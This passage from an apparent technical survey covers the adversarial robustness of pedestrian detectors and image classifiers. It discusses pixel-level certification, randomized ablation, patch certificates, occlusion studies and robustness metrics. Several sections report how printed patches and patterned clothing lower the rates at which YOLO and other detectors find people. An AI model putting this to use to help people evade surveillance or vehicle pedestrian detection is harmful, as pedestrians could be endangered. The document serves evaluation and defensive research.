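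These checks were stricter than necessary, because they let all 34 pixels in a block change at once when the budget allowed only four. If each pixel could lower the margin by at most 0.1, changing all 34 could lower it by 3.4, but changing any four could lower it by only 0.4. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) shows how to use the smaller figure in the layer-by-layer calculation. This made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests.

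The newest of these verifiers, *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), can also group the cases by pixels that must be among those changed. In an example with a budget of two pixels and a margin of 0.6, pixel A can lower the margin by at most 0.5, pixel B by at most 0.4 and every other pixel by at most 0.05. A single bound for all pairs would be 0.9, which exceeds the margin and so proves nothing. But any pair that includes a pixel other than A and B can lower the margin by at most 0.55, which is safe, so only the pair of A and B still needs an exact check. FocusBranch times a sample of cases on each image to choose whether to start with groups like these or with covering blocks.

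Deng and colleagues tested 13 classifiers, mostly on digits and small pictures of clothing, and usually allowed 30 minutes per image. They first ran σ-zero, the gradient search by Cinà and colleagues, and excluded every image on which it found a failure within the pixel budget. With a budget of five pixels, 740 cases remained across 11 of the classifiers. FocusBranch proved 641 of them safe, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the tighter calculation and 100 for the original CoVerD.

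Such proofs are still far from feasible for person detectors. The largest network in these tests had 34,688 neurons and was checked only for changes to at most three pixels. A 640 by 480 photograph has about 4.8 × 10^15 sets of three pixels, two thousand times the number of five-pixel sets in a digit image. Hiding a person may require changing hundreds of pixels.

### Voting over mostly blank copies

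Verifiers like FocusBranch analyze an existing model. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, instead build a classifier whose robustness is easy to prove. They make thousands of copies of an image, each with all but k randomly chosen pixels blanked out. A network trained on such copies labels each one, and the classifier outputs the most common label. An attacker who changes a few pixels can influence only the copies that keep at least one of them.

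The share of copies that escape is simple to calculate. Suppose an attacker has altered r of the image's N pixels. The first altered pixel is among the N − k blanked ones with probability (N − k) / N. If it is, the second is also blank with probability (N − k − 1) / (N − 1), and so on. The probability that a copy misses all r altered pixels is therefore

P = (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − r + 1)/(N − r + 1).

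Such a copy looks the same whether it comes from the original image or the altered one, so the network gives it the same label. Only the other copies, a share of 1 − P, can change their votes. A label with a share p of the votes on the original image must keep at least p − (1 − P), and it is certain to win if

p − (1 − P) > 1/2.

If each copy of a CIFAR-10 picture keeps 50 of its 1,024 pixels, the formula gives these values:

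| Altered pixels | Copies that contain one | Votes needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 54.9% |
| 5 | 22.2% | 72.2% |
| 10 | 39.5% | 89.5% |
| 13 | 48.0% | 98.0% |
| 14 | 50.6% | impossible |

If 90% of the copies vote "dog", the picture is certified against any change to ten or fewer pixels, or 0.98% of its area. Altering ten pixels could take at most 39.5% of the votes away from "dog", leaving it with 50.5%. Altering 11 could leave it with 47.5%, short of a majority.

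The last row shows a ceiling that training can't raise. Once more than half of the copies contain an altered pixel, even a unanimous vote isn't enough for a proof. Dai and Gifford's limit on robustness allows exceptions that might include every photograph, but this ceiling applies to each image separately. Keeping fewer pixels raises the ceiling but makes the copies harder to recognise. The next table gives Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10, with ceilings calculated from the formula.

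| Pixels kept | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Median certified pixels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.4% | 6 | 27 |
| 50 | 74.2% | 7 | 13 |
| 75 | 78.3% | 7 | 9 |
| 100 | 80.9% | 6 | 6 |
| 125 | 83.3% | 5 | 5 |
| 150 | 85.2% | 4 | 4 |

With 100 or more pixels kept, the median picture reaches the ceiling, so a better network couldn't raise the median. With 25 kept, poor recognition limits the certificates. An ordinary network of the same design was right on 93.0% of unaltered pictures, so a median certificate of seven pixels means giving up about 15 percentage points of accuracy. The loss is much smaller on handwritten digits, where keeping 45 of the 784 pixels gave 96.7% accuracy and a median certificate of eight pixels. On ImageNet, keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gave a median certificate of 16 pixels, or 0.03% of the image, and 61.0% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for an ordinary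 network.

The input has to mark which pixels are missing. Levine and Feizi store each colour value together with its inverse, so that black is (0, 1), white is (1, 0) and a missing pixel is (0, 0). A similar method that fills in missing pixels with random values had a median certificate of only one colour value on ImageNet, because the network couldn't distinguish real pixels from noise.

These certificates are statistical because there are too many ways to choose 50 pixels out of 1,024 to classify every copy. Levine and Feizi instead sampled 10,000 copies per image and calculated a lower limit on p that holds with 95% confidence. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) used 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence. They certified the correct label against changes to five pixels for 63.6% of CIFAR-10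 pictures and 60.8% of ImageNet photographs.

The voting classifier's 63.6% on CIFAR-10 is high compared with the results of attacks on other models. At the same budget of five pixels, the best attacks left an ordinary classifier correct on about 6% of pictures and sAT, a model trained against few-pixel attacks, correct on 71.2%. Since 71.2% is an upper bound and 63.6% is a lower bound, the voting classifier may be at least as robust as sAT at five pixels, but it is about ten points less accurate on unaltered pictures.

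Jia and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can't support a larger certificate for the winning label. For any larger number of altered pixels, that label would lose or tie on some network with the same votes on the original image.

The method looks hard to extend to finding people in large photographs. Suppose a model classified many partial copies of a 640 by 480 photograph, a vote over the results decided whether it contained a person, and the aim was to certify that decision against 200 altered pixels. Each copy could keep at most about 1,060 of the 307,200 pixels. If the person filled 10,000 pixels, a typical copy would keep only about 35 of them, scattered over the body, and the model would have to classify nearly all the copies correctly.

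### A guarantee for detectors against one patch

A proof for a detector is easier if the altered pixels must lie together. In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) considered an attacker who tries to hide an object by placing one square patch, with any content, anywhere in the image. For each object with a certificate, their system either draws a box on at least part of it or raises an alert.

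DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that only estimates where objects are. Each feature in the second network depends on a region of 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can corrupt only the features whose regions it touches. If the second network strongly indicates an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert. If only the detector finds an object, the system keeps the detector's result, because the second network often misses real objects.

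The proof checks one patch position at a time. The system replaces negative evidence with zero, so the worst a patch can do, whatever it looks like, is reduce the evidence from the features it touches to zero. For each position, the proof sets that evidence to zero and checks whether a large enough cluster of evidence remains inside the object's true box. If one remains at every position, the object is certified.

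Xiang and Mittal tested a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 0.6% of the resized image. They used everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC and COCO, and images taken from a car from KITTI. The table gives the share of objects with certificates when the ordinary detector was YOLOv4. Xiang and Mittal set YOLOv4's confidence threshold so that it found 80% of objects in unaltered images, or 60% for COCO.

| Images | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it |
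|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| COCO | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| KITTI | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |

These rates combine all classes, so they aren't rates for people. They vary widely with object size and are better for classes of larger objects. For dogs in PASCAL VOC, the rate with a nearby patch was about 60%. Many objects are also too small for a fair test with the patch on top of them. More than 44% of objects in COCO are smaller than the patch, which could cover them completely.

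The second network limits the result more than the ordinary detector does. When Xiang and Mittal replaced the ordinary detector with a hypothetical one that made no mistakes on unaltered images, the rate for a distant patch on PASCAL VOC rose only from 24.6% to 28.6%.

The guarantee is weaker than a guarantee of detection. A box that touches part of a pedestrian may still fail the usual overlap limit of 0.5. An alert replaces the whole list of boxes, which might be acceptable in a car that can hand control back to its driver, but only if false alerts are rare. False alerts occurred on 1.7% of unaltered KITTI images. At 30 frames a second, that would average one every two seconds, although in real video they would probably cluster. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than one percentage point on all three datasets.

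A patch certificate also gives no useful lower bound on s(x), because s(x) allows scattered changes. In an image of 416 by 416 pixels, an attacker can alter a grid of 144 pixels spaced 33 apart, so that every 33-by-33 region contains at least one. The proof would then have to set all the evidence to zero, even though only 0.08% of the image had changed. An object can therefore be certified against a patch of 1,024 pixels but not against 144 scattered pixels.

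### The gap between proof and search

For small classifiers, proof and search sometimes give the same answer. The table shows robust accuracy for three of the networks that Deng and colleagues tested, each on 100 images. Where there are two figures, the lower comes from proofs and the higher from search.

| Network | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional, 3,604 neurons | 84% | 74% | 67% | 55–62% |
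| Digits, fully connected, 1,000 neurons | 91% | 81–82% | 47–68% | 13–59% |
| Clothing, convolutional, 4,504 neurons | 68% | 54–60% | 32–54% | 4–47% |

The proofs show that the search was very accurate at small budgets. Across the 12 networks for digits and clothing, σ-zero found no failure with three pixels in 949 cases, and FocusBranch proved 948 of them safe. With four pixels, FocusBranch proved 839 of 849 safe. The search therefore missed at most one failure at three pixels and ten at four. At six pixels, FocusBranch proved only 367 of 646 cases safe, probably because most of the others needed more than 30 minutes, not because σ-zero had become unreliable. On networks this small, the searched value seems to be a better estimate than the proven one when the two differ. That may not be true of larger models such as sAT, on which different searches gave very different results.

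The gap is wider for the voting classifier. Levine and Feizi attacked their digit classifier with a search that used only its outputs. The search had to alter a median of 31 pixels, while the median certificate was eight, so the median s(x) is between 1.1% and 4.0%. A better search might lower the upper figure, but the lower figure can't rise much, because when each vote is based on 45 of the 784 pixels, even a unanimous result can't certify more than 11.

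## Scattered pixels, solid patches and partly hidden people

A pixel budget lets the altered pixels lie anywhere in the image. Software can easily scatter changes through an image file, but scattered changes are hard to produce in a street. Suppose a person 1.7 metres tall appears 100 pixels high, so that each pixel covers about 1.7 centimetres of the body. A painted spot of that size on a coat fills one pixel if it lines up with the camera's grid. At twice the distance it fills only a quarter of a pixel, and the camera blends it with the cloth around it. A solid region survives a change of distance much better. People can print or wear one, and a pole or a parked car can produce one by accident.

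Let b(x) be the smallest fraction of the image that a solid square must cover before the detector misses the person, if the square can have any content and any position. Let g(x) be the smallest fraction if the square must also be plain grey. Each restriction can only raise the minimum, so

s(x) ≤ b(x) ≤ g(x).

Roughly, s(x) applies to an edited file, b(x) to a printed card, and g(x) to an obstruction such as a signboard. A detector can have a very low s(x) and still find people partly hidden by signboards.

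### The same number of pixels in different shapes

The contour study by Zhang and colleagues shows how much s(x) and b(x) can differ. They changed at most 5% of each person's area and compared several arrangements of the changed pixels. The table gives the share of 1,000 people that four of their nine detectors still found. The Mask R-CNN model is a two-stage detector built on the Swin transformer.

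| Arrangement of the changed pixels | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN (Swin) | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.1% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| One square | 11.5% | 85.0% | 81.7% | 94.5% |
| Four squares | 17.0% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 90.4% |
| Grid of thin lines | 0.2% | 28.3% | 41.0% | 75.3% |
| Body outline | 0.7% | 9.7% | 24.4% | 25.3% |
| Scattered over the image | 0.3% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 21.8% |
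| Outline, with pixels scattered around it where the outline alone failed | 0.1% | 2.0% | 10.7% | 5.2% |

Zhang and colleagues optimised the colours in every case, so the differences come mainly from where the pixels lie. The arrangement also changes which detector looks more robust. With one square, DETR finds more people than Mask R-CNN, but with the most damaging arrangement it finds half as many as Mask R-CNN.

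In one example, the pixel limit was raised in steps until DETR missed the person. A single square had to cover around 30% of the person's area, while changes along the outline needed less than 3%. For that person, b(x) is therefore at most about 30% of the body and s(x) is below 3%. The true gap could be narrower, because the square stayed in a fixed place and might have needed less area elsewhere.

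This is partly because a thin line reaches much more of the body than a square with the same number of pixels. If a person fills 10,000 pixels, 5% is 500 pixels, which makes a square about 22 pixels wide. If the body is simplified to a rectangle of 70 by 143 pixels, its perimeter is about 426 pixels, so 500 pixels are enough for a line one pixel wide all the way round it.

Detectors also seem to be sensitive to changes along an object's outline. Zhang and colleagues altered equally large areas inside, outside and along the outlines of objects in 500 images. They scored the damage from 0, for the least effective area in an image, to 100, for the most effective. With DETR, areas along the outline averaged 14.9, those inside 12.0 and those outside 9.4. With YOLOv3, the outline and the inside scored almost the same, at 31.1 and 30.7. Spreading the pixels out probably matters more than placing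 them on the outline, since the grid of thin lines did far more damage than the square.

Requiring the altered pixels to be connected doesn't make the alteration realistic, because they can still form an outline or thin lines like those that entrants drew in the 2020 contest. A test meant to represent objects in a street needs a rule about how compact the region must be.

People were harder to hide with a square than other objects were. DETR still found 94.5% of people but 71.8% of other objects, while Faster R-CNN found 85.0% and 57.3%. Results for objects in general may therefore understate how well detectors find people despite a solid patch.

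### Printed patches and patterned clothing

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) tested a printed square meant to hide people from YOLOv2. The square was about 40 centimetres wide, and a person could hold it in front of the body. If a person 1.7 metres tall has a bounding box 0.7 metres wide, the square covers about 13% of the box.

Thys and colleagues pasted the pattern over people in photographs of pedestrians. YOLOv2 found 26% of the people with the chosen pattern in front of them, and 87% with a square of random noise in the same place. The figure without any square is 100% by definition, because the researchers took the detector's own boxes as the correct answers. The chosen pattern tended to fail when it wasn't centred on the person. The researchers also filmed people holding a printed copy and report that it worked quite well if held in the right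 position, but they give no detection rates. The pattern did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

More recent work has tried smaller prints and newer detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a printed square 24 centimetres wide, or about 5% of the same box. It also tested patterns pasted onto photographs from the collection that Thys and colleagues used. Patterns designed for the detector under test reduced mAP from 100% to 7.0% for YOLOv9 and 28.4% for Faster R-CNN. Larger patches were more effective.

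Yan and colleagues then filmed volunteers wearing the print at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination. The print worked better at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5, and best when the volunteer faced the camera. A car needs to detect pedestrians from much further away, where the print would fill far fewer pixels.

In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested longer distances and a much larger altered region. Their pattern covers clothing and about 85% of the body. They recorded ten videos, five indoors and five outdoors, with cameras mounted 3 and 5 metres above the ground. The detector was a small version of YOLOv5, and a detection counted only if its score and its overlap with the person both exceeded 0.5. The table gives the share of detections for ordinary clothing, the new pattern and two earlier ones.

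| Clothing | Standing | Turning | Swinging arms | Walking | Running | Sneaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NatPatch, designed to look natural | 75.4% | 79.2% | 88.7% | 85.3% | 82.5% | 72.9% |
| AdvTexture | 8.4% | 21.7% | 61.3% | 53.3% | 48.9% | 16.8% |
| AdvSerial | 8.7% | 17.6% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 7.5% |

The patterns covered equal areas, but the detector found a standing person 75.4% of the time with one pattern and less than 9% of the time with the others. Posture also affected detection, and Huang and colleagues suggest that moving limbs hide parts of the pattern and expose more of the body's natural shape. That fits the higher detection rates for walking and swinging arms, but it doesn't explain why a running person was harder to detect than a walking one.

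To test the effect of distance, they filmed a person walking from 5 to 30 metres away. In good light, the detectors remained stable when the person wore ordinary clothing. When the person wore the pattern, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 mostly gave scores below 0.5, while Faster R-CNN and a version of DETR were fairly reliable at close range but got worse further away. The clothing covers the same share of the body at any distance, so that share alone can't predict whether a detector will find the wearer.

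In a simulated road intersection, YOLOv2 also missed the wearer for several frames in a row, typically about 11 and at most about 29. If a person counted as lost only after 30 consecutive missed frames, none of these runs would have been a failure.

It is less clear how far the results apply to other detectors. When tested with a pattern designed on YOLOv2, a small YOLOv8 model still found 63.8% of people and a small YOLOv12 model found 92.4%. Huang and colleagues give conflicting figures for Faster R-CNN. Patterns designed on YOLO models made it fail in 79% of cases in one comparison and in no more than 30% in another.

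A much broader test, *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), found weaker effects. It put 13 published patterns on simulated pedestrians and ran 48 detectors on the images, with the same viewpoints, distances and weather for every pattern, which is nearly impossible with real cameras. Most of the patterns reduced the share of people found by less than 20%. Lian and colleagues think that flat patterns work only in a narrow range of conditions, and that the newer detectors in their test were harder to fool than the ones the patterns were designed to fool. The test came before AdvSerial, and a simulator may not reproduce printed cloth accurately, but the results are a good reason not to treat the lowest detection rates in the table as typical.

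### People behind cars and other obstacles

Ordinary obstructions are far more common than adversarial clothing. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) notes that more than 70% of pedestrians in one well-known driving dataset are partly hidden in at least one frame. The definition of "heavy" occlusion varies between datasets, from 35% to 75% of the person hidden in CityPersons to more than 80% in EuroCity Persons.

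Gilroy and colleagues therefore built a test with a finer scale. It contains 820 people in 724 images, with between 0% and 99% of each person's body hidden. Some of the obstacles were in the original images and others were pasted in. The researchers identified the visible body parts, estimated how much of the body's surface was hidden, and grouped the people into bands ten percentage points wide, with at least 55 people in each.

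For most of the seven detectors, the share of people found began to fall markedly once more than half of the body was hidden, but for RetinaNet this happened at about 30%. Two fast one-stage detectors, SSD and SSDlite, kept finding most people until about 60% of the body was hidden, but they produced roughly a hundred times as many false boxes as Faster R-CNN. CenterNet drew the most accurate boxes for people up to 80% hidden, and Mask R-CNN did best beyond that.

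The confidence threshold affects these curves. For one partly hidden pedestrian, SSD produced 84 boxes, and the only correct one scored about 0.2. Faster R-CNN produced four boxes, and its correct one scored 0.88. At a threshold of 0.5, SSD would have missed this person, so its apparent tolerance of obstructions depends on accepting detections with very low scores.

The overlap rule can also count a detected person as missed. In some datasets, the true box covers the whole body, including an estimate of the hidden part. If a car hides the lower half of a pedestrian and the detector draws a box tightly around the upper half, the overlap is only 0.5, and a slightly smaller box would count as a miss.

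The position of the obstruction matters too. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. Labels showed which of 17 points on each body were visible. At a threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a point on the lower body was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 percentage points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head.

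These figures don't compare equal areas. A parked car usually hides the ankles, knees and hips together, so when an ankle is hidden, much of the body often is too. The eyes and nose also count as hidden when a person faces away from the camera, even if nothing blocks the view of the person. The low number for the head is therefore weak evidence that covering the head is harmless. Gilroy and colleagues provide better evidence. As more of the body was hidden, the three detectors they tested got worse in much the same way whether or not the head was visible.

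Detectors varied widely in how much they depended on the legs. A hidden left ankle was associated with a miss rate about 6 percentage points higher for Cascade R-CNN, which missed the fewest people overall, and about 33 points higher for a small general-purpose YOLOv12 model.

What hides a person can matter even when the hidden share is the same. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) separates pedestrians hidden by objects from those hidden by other pedestrians. In a crowd, a detector may find two people but then discard the box for the one behind as a duplicate because it overlaps the other box so much. A signpost covering the same part of the body wouldn't cause that error.

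Ordinary driving images also make it hard to separate the effects of obstruction and distance. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones in KITTI, a set of images taken from a car. Pedestrians with something in front of them were on average 16.9 metres away, compared with 13.2 metres for those without, so distance may account for some of the difference in misses.

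### Chosen and accidental coverings of the same size

Two of the clothing and patch studies included controls that separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the area it covers. Both sets of results are for YOLOv2.

| Covering | People found with a plain or random covering | People found with a chosen pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Square in front of the body (Thys and colleagues) | 87% (noise) | 26% |
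| Clothing over most of the body (Huang and colleagues) | 83% (white), 87% (grey), 86% (noise) | 10% |

The content of the covering clearly caused most of the missed detections. White clothing can change nearly every pixel on the torso and limbs, yet the detector still found more than four in five people because their shape remained visible. DETR, by contrast, missed almost everyone after changes to 5% of the body along and around its outline. The fraction altered is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the shape and content of the alteration.

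Random noise is only a rough substitute for a real obstacle. A pole or a car is usually smoother than noise and often rises from the ground instead of floating in front of the chest. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) reports a more controlled test, in which a black rectangle covered a growing share of each object's box. The model had to judge which way the object was facing, to within 30 degrees.

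| Share of the box covered | Correct |
|---|---|
| 0% | 79.8% |
| 40% | 74.8% |
| 50% | 70.8% |
| 70% | 44.0% |
| 80% | 20.4% |

The curve resembles the one for pedestrians, declining slowly until about half of the object is covered and steeply after that, though this isn't a test of detection or of people.

Neither curve measures g(x), because the curves show how often a model succeeds with obstructions wherever they happen to fall, while g(x) assumes the worst position. If the legs matter as much as they seem to for some detectors, a plain board covering a third of the body could hide a person when it is in front of the legs and make no difference elsewhere. To measure g(x), a tester could try a grey rectangle at every position over each person and increase its size until the detector failed. Unlike a search for scattered pixels, this search is small enough to do exhaustively. A square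 20 pixels wide has only 21 × 81 = 1,701 positions inside a box of 40 by 100 pixels.

### How much human observers need to see

People also make more mistakes when something covers part of an object, but what covers it seems to matter much less to them. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), 165 participants recognised 93.0% of uncovered objects and between 85.5% and 87.4% of partly covered ones, depending on which of three kinds of covering hid them. That range is about two percentage points, compared with a gap of 61 points between random noise and a chosen pattern in the 2019 test of YOLOv2. The comparison favours the human observers, however, because nobody had designed the coverings to fool them, and the objects were not specifically people.

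The best evidence on partly hidden people comes from video. In *Detecting Invisible People* (2020), ten annotators drew boxes around people who were less than 10% visible, and their boxes still agreed fairly well, with an overlap-based agreement of 60%. The performance of the detectors that Gilroy and colleagues tested began to fall at much lower levels of obstruction.

The annotators had an important advantage over the detectors, which saw only still images. Each person had been visible for at least ten frames before disappearing behind something, so the annotators could work out where the person must be without recognising anyone in the current frame. A fairer test would show human observers the same still images, in the same ten-point bands of hidden body area. It would also give an estimate of e(x), the fraction at which people lose sight of the pedestrian, for obstructions that drivers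 meet every day.

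## What makes a result robust or brittle

Measuring s(x) on a thousand photographs gives a thousand numbers. A tester has to combine them to call a detector robust or brittle, and the method can determine which of two detectors is rated more robust.

The table shows three hypothetical detectors tested on the same large set of photographs, each containing one person. The first row gives the smallest number of pixels that must change before the detector misses the person.

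| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels needed | 100 on every image | 1 on a tenth of images, 111 on the rest | 1 to 199, spread evenly |
| Mean | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Median | 100 | 111 | 100 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 100 | 1 | about 10 |
| Robust accuracy at 1 pixel | 100% | 90% | 99.5% |
| Robust accuracy at 50 pixels | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Robust accuracy at 100 pixels | 0% | 90% | 50% |

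All three have the same mean. B has the highest median and does best at a budget of 100 pixels, while A does best at 50.

A safety engineer would treat A and B differently. No fault or attack that changes fewer than 100 pixels can make A miss anyone, and the engineer can design around that limit. B has no such limit, because for one person in ten, changing a single well-chosen pixel makes B miss them. If those people are all far from the camera or all wear dark coats, the risk always falls on the same kind of pedestrian. But if the engineer can recognise the weak images in advance and cover them with another sensor, B may be the better choice, because it withstands slightly larger changes on the rest.

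A curve of robust accuracy against pixel budget contains all of these summaries. The median is the lowest budget at which the curve falls to 50% or less. The mean is the area under the curve. If R(k) is the robust accuracy at k pixels, then

mean = R(0) + R(1) + R(2) + …

because an image that needs four pixels counts in R(0), R(1), R(2) and R(3). For B, the sum is 1 + 110 × 0.9 = 100.

Real results can be as lopsided as B's. In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, Kotyan and Vargas (2019) attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers on 100 pictures each, changing up to 127 pixels per picture. The area they report for CapsNet, a network with an unusual design, works out to a mean of about 25 pixels per picture, compared with about 11 for the more conventional AllConv. Yet changing a single pixel fooled CapsNet on 21% of pictures and AllConv on only 11%. CapsNet's median was between 6 and 10 pixels, much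 lower than its mean. Twelve of its pictures resisted even 127 changed pixels, and if each counts as 127, they make up more than half of CapsNet's total. Kotyan and Vargas warn that a few very resistant images can make a model look good without any improvement on the others.

### Low thresholds and sudden drops

In this field, "brittle" usually means that a small change is enough to cause a failure. Engineers call glass brittle because it breaks without bending first, even if breaking it takes a large force. In the engineers' sense, A is the most brittle of the three detectors, since it finds everyone at 99 pixels and nobody at 100. C loses only about half a percentage point of accuracy with each extra pixel. An operator could notice C getting worse and react, but would see no decline in A before it failed.

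Fang, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance*, built the second meaning into a score. They tested seven pedestrian detectors on five surveillance videos and on versions that they had degraded step by step, including 20 levels of random noise. They scored accuracy on the good video separately from stability, which requires accuracy to fall slowly and steadily as the video gets worse. If A is the accuracy on the original video and A′ the accuracy on a degraded one, the penalty for that level is

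((A′ − A) / A)², up to a maximum of 1.

The penalty is the square of the proportion of accuracy lost, so a detector whose accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.54 is penalised 0.01, and one whose accuracy falls to 0.30 is penalised 0.25. Losing half the accuracy once counts as much as losing a tenth 25 times, so gradual decline is penalised less than collapse. Fang and colleagues add another penalty when accuracy rises as the video deteriorates, because such a detector is hard to predict. Their noise affects nearly every pixel, so the results don't show how small a part of an image must change before a detector misses a person.

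If a model's accuracy rises when the attack is allowed to change more pixels, that suggests the attack's search is weak. In Kotyan and Vargas's test, the attack on one defended classifier succeeded on 16% of pictures with one pixel and 12% with three. If both attacks used the same pictures, the three-pixel search missed alterations that the one-pixel search had found.

### Where to draw the line

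The curve has no built-in threshold between "brittle" and "robust." Kotyan and Vargas propose levels of 1, 3, 5 and 10 pixels, and call a model safe at a level if the attack never succeeds there. None of their ten classifiers was safe even at one pixel, so the levels couldn't distinguish between them. The meaning of each level also depends on image size, since ten pixels are about 1% of a CIFAR-10 picture but only 0.003% of a 640 by 480 photograph.

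McCoppin and colleagues set a minimum accuracy instead of a number of pixels. Below this "viability threshold", they reason, nobody would use the system, so any accuracy it still has is worth nothing. Their score, expected viable performance, is the area under the accuracy curve up to the point where accuracy drops below the threshold. They worked with the L2 distance, but the same calculation works for pixel counts:

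| Minimum accuracy | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 100 | 100 | 28 |
| 95% | 100 | 1 | 10 |

Raising the minimum accuracy from 85% to 95% leaves A's score unchanged but removes nearly all of B's. The choice of minimum also affected real models' scores. With a minimum of 70% on CIFAR-10, a classifier trained against L2 changes of up to 0.5 scored higher than classifiers trained against larger changes. The latter were more accurate when the changes were large, but their accuracy there was below 70%, so it did not count toward their scores.

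McCoppin and colleagues want to base the minimum accuracy on the costs of the application. In their example, a machine that sorts handwritten mail stops saving money once its error rate exceeds 5%. Without such a figure, they suggest a default based on the number of classes, such as 75% for two and 25% for ten. Finding or missing a person could count as two classes, but a 75% minimum would let a detector miss one pedestrian in four, which is hardly viable in a car.

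Comparing models doesn't establish a cut-off either. XCiT was the most robust of the ImageNet classifiers discussed earlier, but it was still brittle by almost any absolute standard, since changing 0.04% of the pixels made it fail on more than half of the images.

### When the distance changes the ranking

A model's rank can also depend on how the tester measures changes to the image. Kotyan and Vargas ran one attack that changed a few pixels by any amount (L0) and another that changed every colour value slightly (L-infinity). The table gives the share of pictures on which each attack succeeded. The hardened ResNet had been trained on pictures altered within an L-infinity limit.

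| Classifier | 10 pixels changed by any amount | Every value changed by up to 10 out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 57% | 97% |
| AllConv | 77% | 75% |
| DenseNet | 78% | 74% |
| ResNet | 85% | 83% |
| WideResNet | 94% | 100% |
| ResNet, hardened | 86% | 57% |

CapsNet resists the few-pixel attack best, but it almost always fails under the attack that makes faint changes across the whole image. Hardening made ResNet much more resistant to these faint changes, but no more resistant to strong changes in ten pixels. A developer could therefore give readers opposite impressions of the same model by truthfully reporting the result of one attack or the other.

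The two measures may still often agree about which networks of conventional design are better. Kotyan and Vargas also ranked seven undefended classifiers by the area under each curve. CapsNet, which has an unconventional design, came first for pixel changes and fourth for faint changes, but the other six kept the same order under both distances. With samples of only 100 pictures, a gap of a few percentage points between classifiers means little.

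Two attacks with similar success rates can still succeed on different images. The two attacks' success rates on ResNet differ by only two percentage points, but about 17% of the images were vulnerable to just one of them. Some of this may be because the searches differed in size. The ten-pixel attack had to set 50 numbers (a position and a colour for each pixel), while the faint-change attack had to set 3,072.

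### Large objects, small objects and crowds

The choice of test images can matter as much as the choice of distance. Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, studied open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever objects a text prompt names. They tested 45 versions of six detectors on objects in general, mainly using pixelation: they shrank each image and enlarged it again, which destroys fine detail. Their measure of relative robustness is

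1 − (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on degraded images) / accuracy on clean images,

which is simply the share of the original accuracy that remains. One small YOLO model fell from 37.5% to 5.3% and scored 0.14. A large transformer-based detector fell from 50.8% to 44.7% and scored 0.88.

The detectors were more robust on objects covering at least 96 by 96 pixels than on those covering no more than 32 by 32. Nearly all the detectors were very robust when an image contained one object. Robustness began to fall when there were more than three objects and levelled off at around ten. In crowded scenes, the detectors sometimes drew one large box around the whole group, which would leave each person without a matching box.

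The size and number of objects in each image can make a detector look much better on one collection than on another. In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, about 42% of objects are very small and about 12% of images contain a single object. In ODinW-13, a group of 13 smaller datasets, the figures are about 10% and 50%. Under strong pixelation, the same detectors retained about 60% of their accuracy on ODinW-13, nearly twice the share they retained on COCO. Published scores for person detectors are therefore hard to compare without knowing how large the people are and how many appear in each image.

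It is less clear that detectors are inherently worse with small objects. Shrinking an image to an eighth of its width leaves a 96-pixel-wide person 12 pixels wide and a 32-pixel-wide person only 4, so the same pixelation leaves far less detail in the smaller figure. Crowded photographs probably also contain smaller objects, and if so, some of the effect of crowding is due to size.

Pathak and colleagues also found that overlap between objects hardly affected relative robustness, which measures only the further loss caused by degrading the image. Overlap can make a detector miss many more people without changing this score. A detector that finds 80% of separate people in clean images and 48% in pixelated ones scores 0.6, as does one that finds 50% of overlapping people in clean images and 30% in pixelated ones. The finding is therefore compatible with that of Gilroy and colleagues, whose detectors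 lost many pedestrians once obstacles hid more than half of the body.

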